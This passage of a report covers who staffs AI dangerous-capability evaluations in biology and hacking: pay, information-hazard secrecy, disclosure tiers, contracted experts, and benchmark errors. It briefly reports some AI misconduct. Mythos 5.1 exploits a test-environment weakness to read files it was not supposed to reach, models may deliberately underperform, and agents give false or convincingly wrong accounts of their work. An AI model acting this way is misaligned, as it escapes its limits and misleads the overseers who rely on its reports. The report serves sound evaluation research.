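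Higher pay can attract people who already have the skills, which happens quickly but leaves another employer short. It can also persuade people to acquire the skills, which adds to the total but takes years. A pay rise at METR would mostly do the first, because its recruits are largely people who could work at an AI developer. That would still be useful if the aim is for more of these people to work independently of the companies whose models they test.

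Governments have more to gain from higher pay than METR does, because their salaries are so far behind. Raising 20 of the American centre's evaluators from the federal limit to OpenAI's starting salary of $310,000 would cost about $2.3 million a year. That is nearly a quarter of the centre's budget but trivial for the federal government, which would also have to lift the limit. UK AISI's allowance shows that a government can pay specialists nearly double their base salary without changing pay across the civil service. But higher pay would do little to attract candidates put off by the lack of a permanent director or by the possibility of dismissal after a year.

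Salary budgets are likely to go furthest in hiring virologists who have not yet learned machine learning. UK AISI's lowest salary is about what the median American microbiologist earns, and most of its bands are well above that, so it can attract good biologists without matching OpenAI's pay. Keeping them becomes expensive two or three years later, when they know enough about AI to get an offer from a developer. A pay rise at that point would probably keep more evaluators than the same money spent on higher starting salaries.

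## Secrecy about dangerous information, and what it does to training and recruiting

Employers need evaluators who have learned the work, but in biology much of the material that would teach it is private. Governments have classified some of it, and biologists and AI companies withhold a good deal more because they think publishing it could help someone build a weapon.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

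The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk of harm from spreading true information. The most obvious kind is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable reader can work out the details. For example, the first nuclear explosion showed other governments that a bomb was possible.

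Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone points to information that is already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and anyone who singles out the most effective ones saves them the work of searching. Evaluators can hardly avoid this hazard, because a good biology test concentrates on the steps where amateurs get stuck and advice would help. An attacker could use a list of the test's topics to decide what to ask a model, and a table of scores to choose the model.

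Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and study it harder. One example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How biosecurity researchers decide what to share

Biologists usually publish their results. Funders increasingly require them to make their data public, and universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. But biology can't be sorted neatly into safe and dangerous facts, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). For example, a study of how a common medicine works might help someone make a germ resistant to it.

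Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to judge the danger before they start a project, because a public dispute over a finished paper draws attention to its contents. Scientists should then consider how much the information would help well-meaning people and how much it would help attackers, and release it in whatever way most disadvantages attackers. If they are unsure of the danger, they should usually be cautious, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

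The harm from publishing something easy to discover depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated governments probably know it already, so publishing it does little harm. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never reach even a simple insight alone. Biology evaluators worry a good deal about novices, so this reasoning favours withholding even fairly elementary advice. Lewis and colleagues also argue that the most hazardous part of a dangerous project to reveal is the hardest missing piece, which may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of know-how.

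Researchers have disagreed about when to keep dangerous findings secret. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might modify smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. The Australian government thought publication safer, partly because another laboratory might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

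Ten years later, two teams found that H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, and the Dutch government tried to restrict one team's work through export controls. Supporters of publication wanted health officials to know which mutations to watch for, while opponents feared that the sequences would make the virus easier to build. The two sides never settled the argument, but funders adopted policies for vetting proposals for such research before paying for them, roughly as Lewis and colleagues recommend.

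### What evaluators publish and what they keep back

AI developers have tried to turn these ideas into rules for reporting biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about these tests by who should see it.

| Audience | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations, and sample questions without dangerous details |
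| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, general information about elicitation |
| Only parties responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, private question sets, and data used to train a model to do better on biology tests |

The Forum's rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't cause harm. Details of a model's weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Some experts want more openness when a developer says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. People who learn from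 public reports may therefore see more of the tests in which models showed no dangerous ability than of those in which they did.

The Forum's members and advisers could not agree on whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods, which they use to get a model's best performance. Many experts favored publishing them, but there was not enough support to put them in the public tier. The brief suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles, such as giving the model tools, and sharing further detail only with trusted readers.

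Developers also leave out details that have nothing to do with security. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies' reports on new models often omit basic methods, which makes the results hard to interpret. STREAM is their reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. They consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria, including the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the number of runs. A report scores one point, half a point or zero on each criterion.

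STREAM lets a developer withhold dangerous details from its report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the report. Each report should include a sample question and answer, but the developer may black out large parts. In STREAM's invented example, the redactions cover the name of the pathogen, about 600 words of laboratory procedure and about 450 words on containment. A reader learns that the test requires a long, exact procedure and that this question is of about average difficulty, but can't see what makes the answer correct.

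ABC-Bench, the test of biological software tasks, shows that people can learn a lot from an evaluation that is only partly public. Liu and colleagues published the full prompts for designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, including the versions they gave to human experts and the later ones they gave to models. Their early prompts contained biology hints that helped older models, but newer models did better with shorter instructions. The team also noticed that the AI agents kept searching for a manufacturer's manual that their web tool couldn't download, so it put a copy in the test environment. This example shows newcomers how evaluators find and fix a failure unrelated to a model's ability.

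Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the third task, disguising a DNA sequence from suppliers' safety checks. This prompt probably involved the most interesting elicitation, because its wording had to hide the task's purpose. They acknowledged that publishing such an evaluation creates an attention hazard, but judged the benefits greater, partly because they had left out this prompt and the tasks covered abilities "already documented in public literature".

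That second reason is weaker than it looks. Published facts can still create an attention hazard. The reason also doesn't fit the disguise task, since the team says elsewhere in the paper that nobody has published a method for it. Withholding the prompt hides the wording of the test, but readers still learn that the task exists and how well several named models did it.

### What this does to a newcomer

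A software engineer who has taught themselves to test language models and now wants to test them on biology will soon run out of reading material. Public question sets show what a question looks like, but the best-known ones have serious faults, and redacted samples leave out the part that takes expertise. The engineer can learn that a team spent 200 hours on elicitation, but not what the team did.

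Writing your own test is the obvious way to learn, but a beginner can't easily tell which questions are hazardous. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when unsure, which restricts beginners most because they know the least. A beginner who follows this advice will keep the test private, so strangers can't criticize it and nobody else can cite it or build on it. Ignoring the advice could mean publishing something harmful. Lewis and colleagues also argue that withholding information makes accidental misuse by well-meaning people more likely.

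Secrecy also makes it harder for the engineer to show their skill when applying for a job. A programmer can send an employer their code, but a biology evaluator may be able to send only a heavily redacted paper, or nothing. The employer then has to rely on a referee who has seen the work, and without one cannot tell from the application whether the candidate is skilled. A skills test during recruitment, such as UK AISI's take-home exercise for virologists, can help, but the candidate needs some evidence of ability to be invited to take it.

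Employers and researchers have good reason to be wary of strangers. Someone who asks which step in making a virus most amateurs fail at could become an evaluator or an attacker. One careless member of a group can also publish something that everyone else wanted to keep private, which Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, calls the unilateralist's curse. Employers and researchers therefore tend to admit people whom someone they know can vouch for.

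The Forum's middle tier depends on trust of this kind. The Forum's brief lists types of members, such as government agencies and key vendors, but describes no way for an unknown individual to apply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum also plans to share material that is too sensitive to publish, and when it extends its information-sharing to outsiders, it intends to start with other frontier AI companies. A newcomer's surest way in is therefore to get a job at one of these organisations, but to be hired they again face the problem of showing what they can do.

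The shortage of teachers further limits the number of newcomers. If 20 people were able and allowed to teach the sensitive parts, and each could supervise two newcomers for a year, the field could train at most 40 people a year, however many applied. Developers and governments would also need those same 20 people for urgent tests before a model's release. Recruiting through personal introductions probably favours candidates from the same few universities and cities as the teachers, although nobody seems to have measured this.

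These obstacles are smaller for a virologist who wants to learn about AI. Repeated attempts, refusals and token limits work in much the same way on harmless subjects, so they can practise on public questions about mathematics or hacking. An engineer can't use harmless subjects to learn which steps in a weapons project matter. This may be another reason for employers to recruit biologists and teach them to test models, as UK AISI's advert for a virologist suggests it is willing to do.

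### Why hackers can learn in public

Anyone can get much of the training a hacker needs. They can practise on public capture-the-flag challenges, learn about new attacks at conferences, and look for flaws in real products whose makers invite them to. Google has offered more than $31,000 for reports of some flaws. A person with no degree or contacts can build a record of flaws found that employers can check.

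Computer security specialists have agreed ways to publish dangerous discoveries. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who gets time to write a fix before the finder tells the public. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even if no fix exists. The deadline pushes slow companies to act. Once the flaw is public, it can also be used for teaching, because anyone can study it on an old copy of the software.

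Biologists can't simply copy this practice of publishing flaws after a deadline, according to Millett, who works on safety checks for companies that make DNA. Some flaws in the software that checks DNA orders are ordinary bugs that a programmer could fix before the deadline. But others may be ways to obtain a dangerous gene that no change to the software will prevent. If an attacker used such a flaw to make a virus, people could not protect themselves as computer users might, by switching to a different operating system. A deadline would then only let attackers know when to expect the information.

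Prosecutors rarely charge security researchers who test systems without permission, but a biologist who did so could break laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Possessing a controlled gene may be a crime even if the aim is to improve safety. Millett lists five things that a person who finds a flaw should not do, such as publishing it without a fix or testing it without the operator's consent, but says that working out what they should do instead will be much harder.

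How quickly defenders can repair a weakness is a better guide to what evaluators can teach openly than whether the subject is biology or computing. In computing, many people install fixes late, and models such as GLM 5.3 can already turn a published fix into an attack. If AI keeps shortening the time between the two, the case for open disclosure in computer security will weaken. Some hacking tests are already secret for this reason or similar ones, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. People can fix some problems in biology too, as the smallpox drugs show.

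### Whether secrecy hides bad tests

Critics of secrecy argue that nobody can correct a test they haven't seen. The strongest evidence comes from outside AI. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not stop. Because there was no treatment, the journal agreed to their request to publish without the genetic sequence, which an attacker could have used. Withholding the sequence meant that fewer laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about information can make the danger harder to assess.

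AI tests show a similar pattern. Outsiders found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and the clues in WMDP's answer options, only because they could read the questions. Outsiders can't check the disguise task in ABC-Bench this way. Its developers may not have made similar mistakes, and they were frank about the weaknesses of their human baseline, but readers have to take the task's quality largely on trust.

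Companies could also use danger as an excuse to hide embarrassing information. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. STREAM would make such concealment harder, because an independent party would have to see the withheld details. But the standard covers only how well a developer describes a test, so an honest and detailed account of a poor test could get full marks.

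Some evaluators keep even harmless questions private for a separate reason, to stop developers from training models on them. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but a poor one to withhold the grading method or the question writers' experience. Newcomers could learn a good deal from both.

### Sharing without publishing

One alternative to publishing a test in full is tiered access, in which people see more of the test after someone has checked who they are. This seems to work between organisations. The ABC-Bench paper omits one prompt, yet major AI companies have run the benchmark and refer to all three tasks by name in their public reports. People have also tested DNA companies' safety checks with the companies' consent. Millett notes that asking first lets a company verify the tester's intentions, sign a confidentiality agreement and involve the police if necessary.

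METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic showed that an independent reviewer can also check withheld evidence. A similar arrangement might help job applicants, since a government institute that had read an applicant's private tests could confirm their quality to an employer without revealing them. Neither the Forum nor STREAM proposes this, and it would take up the time of the same few experts.

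Vetted courses would give individuals access to sensitive material. The organisers could check applicants' identities and references, then teach a small group that had agreed to keep the material private. Someone would still have to decide whom to trust, but strangers could apply. There seems to be no published comparison of people trained this way with people who had only public material, so it is unclear how much the private material adds.

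Harmless stand-in tasks are supported by the best evidence, at least as a way to measure models. The large trial of novices used a harmless virus and still showed where people got stuck, and the robot task published in ABC-Bench worked in a real laboratory. Learners could use such tasks to practise writing prompts, diagnosing failures and marking answers. But they could not learn from them whether a stand-in requires the same abilities as the dangerous task it replaces, because only someone who understands the dangerous task can judge that. A practical course could teach most of the work openly and leave that judgement to a smaller, vetted group.

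### The American centre stops publishing

In June 2026 the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, stopped publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. Officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the president's new order on frontier models. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to go on testing models and working with other agencies.

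Concern about misuse could justify withholding parts of a report, but it is a weak argument for withholding the whole report. Even the Frontier Model Forum's cautious rules for biology would normally let the public see the main findings, the general method and the limitations. Some findings may have been too sensitive even to summarize, and the Forum allows for that. Britain's AI Security Institute publicly described how OpenAI's newest models had beaten its hardest hacking range.

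In a letter on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help future researchers and that the centre's work helps private organisations to understand frontier models. He also pointed to its research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which let businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it and the centre to work together. The centre had still not resumed its reports by early November, according to ABC News.

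In May the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the White House's unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

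Some of the centre's work still becomes public. In October Scale AI published the chemistry test it had built with the centre, and in November NIST released the centre's draft advice on uplift studies for public comment. A newcomer can still read how the centre thinks people should design such a study. But the centre no longer publishes accounts of how its staff tested a particular model and what they concluded, so a scientist who joins can't count on having one to show the next employer.

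## Hiring outside experts by contract

An employer that can't find one person with both skills can hire an expert in one of them by the hour. Usually a machine-learning team hires the biology or hacking expert, because it needs engineers all year but a virologist only occasionally. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model. A developer that tested ten models a year this way would need about 220 hours of biologists' time, roughly an eighth of one person's working year. It would also struggle to find one employee to replace the three, who had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience and specialities ranging from viruses of the nervous system to gut bacteria.

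### From the search for experts to the score

The team first has to find its experts, and an open call attracts many strangers at once. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers sent 13,000 questions to expert reviewers and first published 3,000, according to Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the final number at 2,500. Tests of weapons-related work need a narrower search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a panel from chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. A doctorate is only a rough guide, since a virologist may never have used the methods in the test, so a sample question is more useful.

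The contract limits what the experts may disclose, because the developer wants to keep its unreleased model secret and whoever owns the questions wants to keep them out of training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure that no model had seen DualChem, its chemistry test. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company that automates chemistry, criticizes older chemistry tests because most of them draw on public databases that models may already have seen. The company prefers to use unpublished experimental results. A contractor with a laboratory can therefore supply data as well as its staff's time.

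Experts also need a common brief so that their work can be compared. *ChemArgus* (2026), a set of chemistry problems, requires every problem to have correct chemistry, have an answer that a solver can derive from the question, and separate reasoning from recall. Anthropic gives its red-teaming experts two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few of the world's leading specialists could offer. The feasibility scale runs from 0 to 3 and rates whether a motivated expert could carry out the resulting plan.

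Other people then check the first group's work. The ChemArgus team had experts review each candidate problem, tested it on models, and piloted it with students, who may be confused by an ambiguity that a specialist would not notice. Grading open-ended answers by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues worked on automatically grading answers about laboratory techniques (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025).

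Whoever commissioned the test has the final say on what the scores mean. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside reviewers are most useful early, while the team can still change the design. It adds that reviewing a method on paper won't reveal mistakes that appear only when the test runs.

Experts can be cheap to hire. The biologists who supplied the human baseline for ABC-Bench earned about $39 an hour on average, but people who can also write the questions and probe the model probably cost more.

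### Who does the work

Developers and governments have named many of their outside partners in the past year.

| Outside organisation | Client or partner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | OpenAI | Question sets, agent tasks and manual sessions on GPT-5.5 |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | Two long virology tasks |
| Frontier Design Group | Anthropic | A 16-hour exercise for biologists working with Mythos 5.1 |
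| Dyno Therapeutics | Anthropic | Two tests on biological sequences, with human scores for comparison |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Three sets of hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra |
| SpecterOps | UK AISI | Simulated networks for hacking tests |
| Scale AI | CAISSI | DualChem |

Deloitte, a general consultancy, and Signature Science, a scientific contractor, built two tasks with SecureBio in which a model has to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

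Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied people to compare the model with. Since 2018 it has given its RNA design challenge to 57 people, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They know both machine learning and biology, but their skill is in modelling genetic sequences, which is different from getting a language model to perform at its best. Other companies will have met other such people, so 57 in about eight years is only weak evidence of how small the group is.

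SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only eight days, from 2 to 9 April, but its tests were ready. The model beat every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. It also beat the experts on newer question sets about molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens. On a fourth set, about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it beat all but one expert, who had answered only two questions.

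The manual sessions produced kinds of evidence that a question set can't provide. In one session, the model proposed a series of experiments based on a research aim and a list of samples. The experiments largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, so the model couldn't have read the answer. In another, it misread a paper and defended its mistake until the biologist pointed it out.

Experts get much less done in an hour without access to a model that has its safeguards removed. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model itself still refused many requests, so SecureBio found it hard to establish how much the model knew in the specialities of two of its three experts. Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used a version with such safeguards removed, though even that version sometimes refused.

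Developers also keep their own pools of experts. OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network of outside specialists in 2023. Anthropic uses internal and external panels. For Mythos 5.1, it asked its STEM Fellows, scientists on a placement at the company, to help for the first time.

Employers with larger volumes of evaluation work can hire professionals through commercial marketplaces such as micro1. Anthropic hires workers through data platforms for jobs including safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its contracts include standards for their wellbeing. Marketplaces suit ordinary chemistry or coding tasks better than questions about weapons, because a client would hesitate to show those questions to people it hadn't vetted itself.

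### DualChem

Scale AI and the US centre published DualChem 20 months after they signed their agreement. That type of agreement lets a federal agency contribute staff and facilities but no money, so the government was a partner rather than a paying customer. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The questions cover designing, making, purifying and validating molecules, and managing the information involved. Government specialists helped set the scope and categories.

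The models averaged about 50%, and the best scored 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. Even with help, they did no better than the average model did alone, and much worse than the best. They may not have known how to use the models well. In the earlier study of novices on biology tasks, models alone often beat the people using them, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* attributes this to users who weren't getting the best out of the models. If the same happened in DualChem, 48% understates what a practised user could do. The result is also weak evidence about true novices, who were part of the reason for the project.

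Scale then had models rate how dangerous various requests were, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that there was no such pattern. So people who build tests still need a chemist to decide which questions are dangerous.

Fenkell said that Scale could build a test like this "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Later tests should go faster, because the agreement and the method already exist. But even a test built in half the time would take ten months, and several generations of models might come out while the experts were writing it.

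### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong (29% in chemistry and biology by FutureHouse's count, 18% by Scale AI's), probably in part because of how its organisers chose questions. They tried each submission on leading models and advanced only those the models failed. A question with a wrong answer key almost always gets through this filter, because a model that answers correctly doesn't match the key.

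Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 submissions have a wrong answer key and that models fail all of them. If models also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those go to the reviewers along with the 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 5% of submissions to 21% of what the reviewers see. If better models fail only 5% of the sound questions, about 48 of those reach the reviewers, and more than half of the questions they see have a wrong key. Filtering with models therefore works worse as models improve, unless the reviewers become much more thorough.

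Thorough review would have been expensive. Reading 13,000 questions once, at five minutes each, takes about 1,080 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 13,000 hours, which is seven or eight years of one person's work.

Two groups have since tried to repair the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Alibaba, made a checked version called HLE-Verified to address ambiguous questions, wrong answers and explanations that don't fit the answer. They warn that such faults distort comparisons between models, though Alibaba has an interest in those comparisons because it develops the Qwen models. Nobody will repair a private test about weapons in this way, so whoever commissions one has to pay for a proper second review.

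### When the experts disagree

Some of the disputed answers may not be errors. The organisers' reviewers disagreed with 18% of the answers to a set of health questions from the exam, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The 29% and 18% figures may therefore differ partly because the two checks had different rules for counting errors.

Experts can disagree widely about how useful a model is. Three chemists rated the help they got from Claude Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on Anthropic's scale, and the third gave it 0, for an average of 2. The third chemist may have been right, may have tried a harder scenario, or may not have known how to get a good answer out of the model. Someone who understands both chemistry and language models could read the transcript and find out which, but a client who receives only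 the score can't.

When so few experts rate a model, the choice of experts can affect the result more than the change of model does. Hiring the same experts for each model reduces this problem. The biologists who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower, and differences between raters can't explain that.

The developer still has to turn such ratings into a decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company's latest decision on biology but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Hiring more experts wouldn't answer that question, because the company has to write down its decision rule before it sees the results.

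### What gets lost between expert and engineer

When software scores a biology test, some of the biologist's knowledge can be lost. SecureBio's test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' safety checks and still assemble into a virus. A program scores each design on five criteria. Anthropic found that the program may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't produce a working virus. It now doubts that the results are very informative about whether the designs would work, and it intends to stop reporting the test.

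Engineering details can matter as much as the biology. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. With the new version, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for its decision, but a virologist who received only the scores might have looked for a biological reason why one model knew more than the other.

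Refusals complicated SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. One of its tests, ABLE, consists of nine tasks from the design of a potentially dangerous protein. In the first task, the model refused in every run, then often described a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the criteria for the original goal. SecureBio reported a raw score, which gave credit for whatever the model produced, and a corrected score, which left out every run that contained a refusal. An engineer using a program to detect refusals might have discarded those runs and missed their useful content, while a biologist might have credited the content without considering what the model would do if it stopped refusing. SecureBio noticed both issues because it employs biologists and also builds and runs its own agent tests.

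Frontier Design Group's exercise came closest to a direct trial of pairs. It matched five biologists who had doctorates with language model experts and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others. The best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The plant disease specialists did catch some things that the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

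This is encouraging for employers who can't find the exact specialist they need. But the exercise had only five teams, and they were solving a scientific problem rather than measuring a model. Every team had a language-model specialist, so the exercise can't show how much that person contributed.

The red-teaming results are less encouraging for people without subject knowledge. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as real figures. According to Anthropic, people who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. The STEM Fellows found that they needed their own scientific knowledge to word questions that got useful answers from the model. If so, good elicitation depends partly on knowing the subject, and a client can't cleanly divide the work between a biologist who supplies facts and an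 engineer who handles the model.

Contractors such as SecureBio employ both machine learning and biosecurity specialists, so they are better placed to judge an odd result while a test is running than a developer that hires a biologist for an afternoon.

### A few contractors with many clients

The same organizations work on many of these projects. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI, built tests that Anthropic uses, and worked with Scale AI on the study of novices. Scale also helped make Humanity's Last Exam and DualChem. The Center for AI Safety helped make that exam and the Virology Capabilities Test.

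A biologist who can test models for four developers does more good than one who works for a single company and waits for its next release. Sharing contractors also lets the public compare models, because most developers report results from the same virology test. But a mistake in a shared test affects the safety assessment of every company that uses it, and an outside check adds little if the outsider wrote the test that the developer already ran. And if two developers finished models in the same week, SecureBio's three biologists would have to halve their hours on each or turn one away.

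The company under test usually chooses its contractor and often pays it. A contractor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid alarming conclusions, even if nobody asks it to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, which is a slight overstatement because UK AISI and CAISI also test some models. The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

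Neutral assignment would remove much of the incentive to please the client, but the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the idea could stay out. The clearinghouse would also need several qualified firms to choose from, and in biology there may be only a few. If it had to exclude anyone who had built the developer's tests, it might have nobody left to send.

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government choose the risks, hire outside firms to build and run the tests, and interpret the results. Scale already works this way with CAISSI and has run similar projects with Britain and South Korea. It has a commercial interest in the plan because it would be a likely candidate for these contracts. Even so, under the plan someone other than the developer would decide what the tests cover.

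Each additional contractor also makes a leak more likely. If each of the Virology Capabilities Test's 68 question writers had a 1% chance of revealing what they had seen, the chance of at least one leak would be about 50%. With three writers it would be about 3%. A client can limit the damage by showing each writer only their own questions. Publishing a test has the same effect as a leak. When Anthropic tests its models on Humanity's Last Exam with search tools, it uses a blocklist, presumably because the answers are now online.

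Contractors also have to keep the model contained. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident minor, but a small biology consultancy that takes on an agent task now also needs someone who can secure a computer system.

### Coding agents as the engineering half

An employer may soon be able to buy the engineering as well, in the form of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, run it and fix the errors. A virologist could describe a test in ordinary English and have an agent build it in Inspect, run it many times and plot the results.

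Parts of this already work, as SecureBio's robot trial and METR's AI-assisted inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in showed. Anthropic lists scientific and engineering work on the command line among the areas where Mythos 5.1 improved most over its predecessors. GPT-5.5 sometimes made simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script, but these are easy to notice because they usually stop the program.

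Agents can save experts a lot of time. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran 16-hour exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours. Most participants thought they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or important. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which an expert with no engineering background might have mistaken for a limit of the model.

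These cases involve writing code, reading text or planning research. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of virologists who build dangerous-capability tests with a coding agent and those who build them with an engineer. The closest evidence is METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations, which had disappointing results. A virologist's help would improve the biology in such designs, but not necessarily how well they measure a model's abilities.

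Suppose a virologist gives an AI agent 50 good questions and asks it to test how well a new model answers them. The agent writes the software, sets a token limit, creates an automatic grader and returns a score of 30%. The virologist can check the questions and a sample of the grades. But the token limit may have cut off the longer answers, the agent may have counted refusals as wrong, and it may have tried only one prompt. An engineer would ask about all three, but the virologist may not know to ask, and 30% looks like a plausible score.

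Anthropic's red-teaming suggests that this is a general problem. People caught the model's errors when they knew enough to challenge it, so an agent is hardest to supervise in the half of the work that its user doesn't understand. An engineer who asks a model to write the virology questions has the same problem. Someone with a working knowledge of both fields would get much more from an agent than either specialist, because they could leave the routine work to it and still recognise a bad result. Agents may therefore reduce the need to master the second field while making some familiarity with it more valuable.

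For now, people still have to decide how hard an attacker would try, which determines the number of attempts and the token limit. They also have to judge whether the model refused, failed or deliberately underperformed, and whether more elicitation would be worthwhile. The agent's own account of its work needs checking too. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but peralice, the pseudonymous researcher who studied cheating, found that a newer Claude model's explanations could be convincing and wrong. This problem is more awkward if the agent and the model under test come from the same company.

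Restricted access to AI models can also prevent the arrangement. The public version of Anthropic's model, Fable 5.1, has safeguards that block some biology and hacking requests, and these may well block a virologist's request for help building a test about dangerous viruses. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology, but only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it. An outside expert would then need the developer's permission both to test its model and to use its agent.

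An inexpensive trial could largely settle how much technical help virologists need to find faults in evaluations. Researchers could plant faults, such as a token limit that is too low or a rubric that rejects a correct answer, in a set of harmless evaluations. They could then count how many of the faults virologists find alone, with a coding agent, and with an engineer.

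## Fellowships and training programmes

Training evaluators takes longer than contracting outside experts, but it increases the number of people with both skills instead of drawing on those who already have them. A virologist or penetration tester can learn to measure what a model can do, or a machine-learning engineer can learn biology or hacking.

### From biology or security to machine learning

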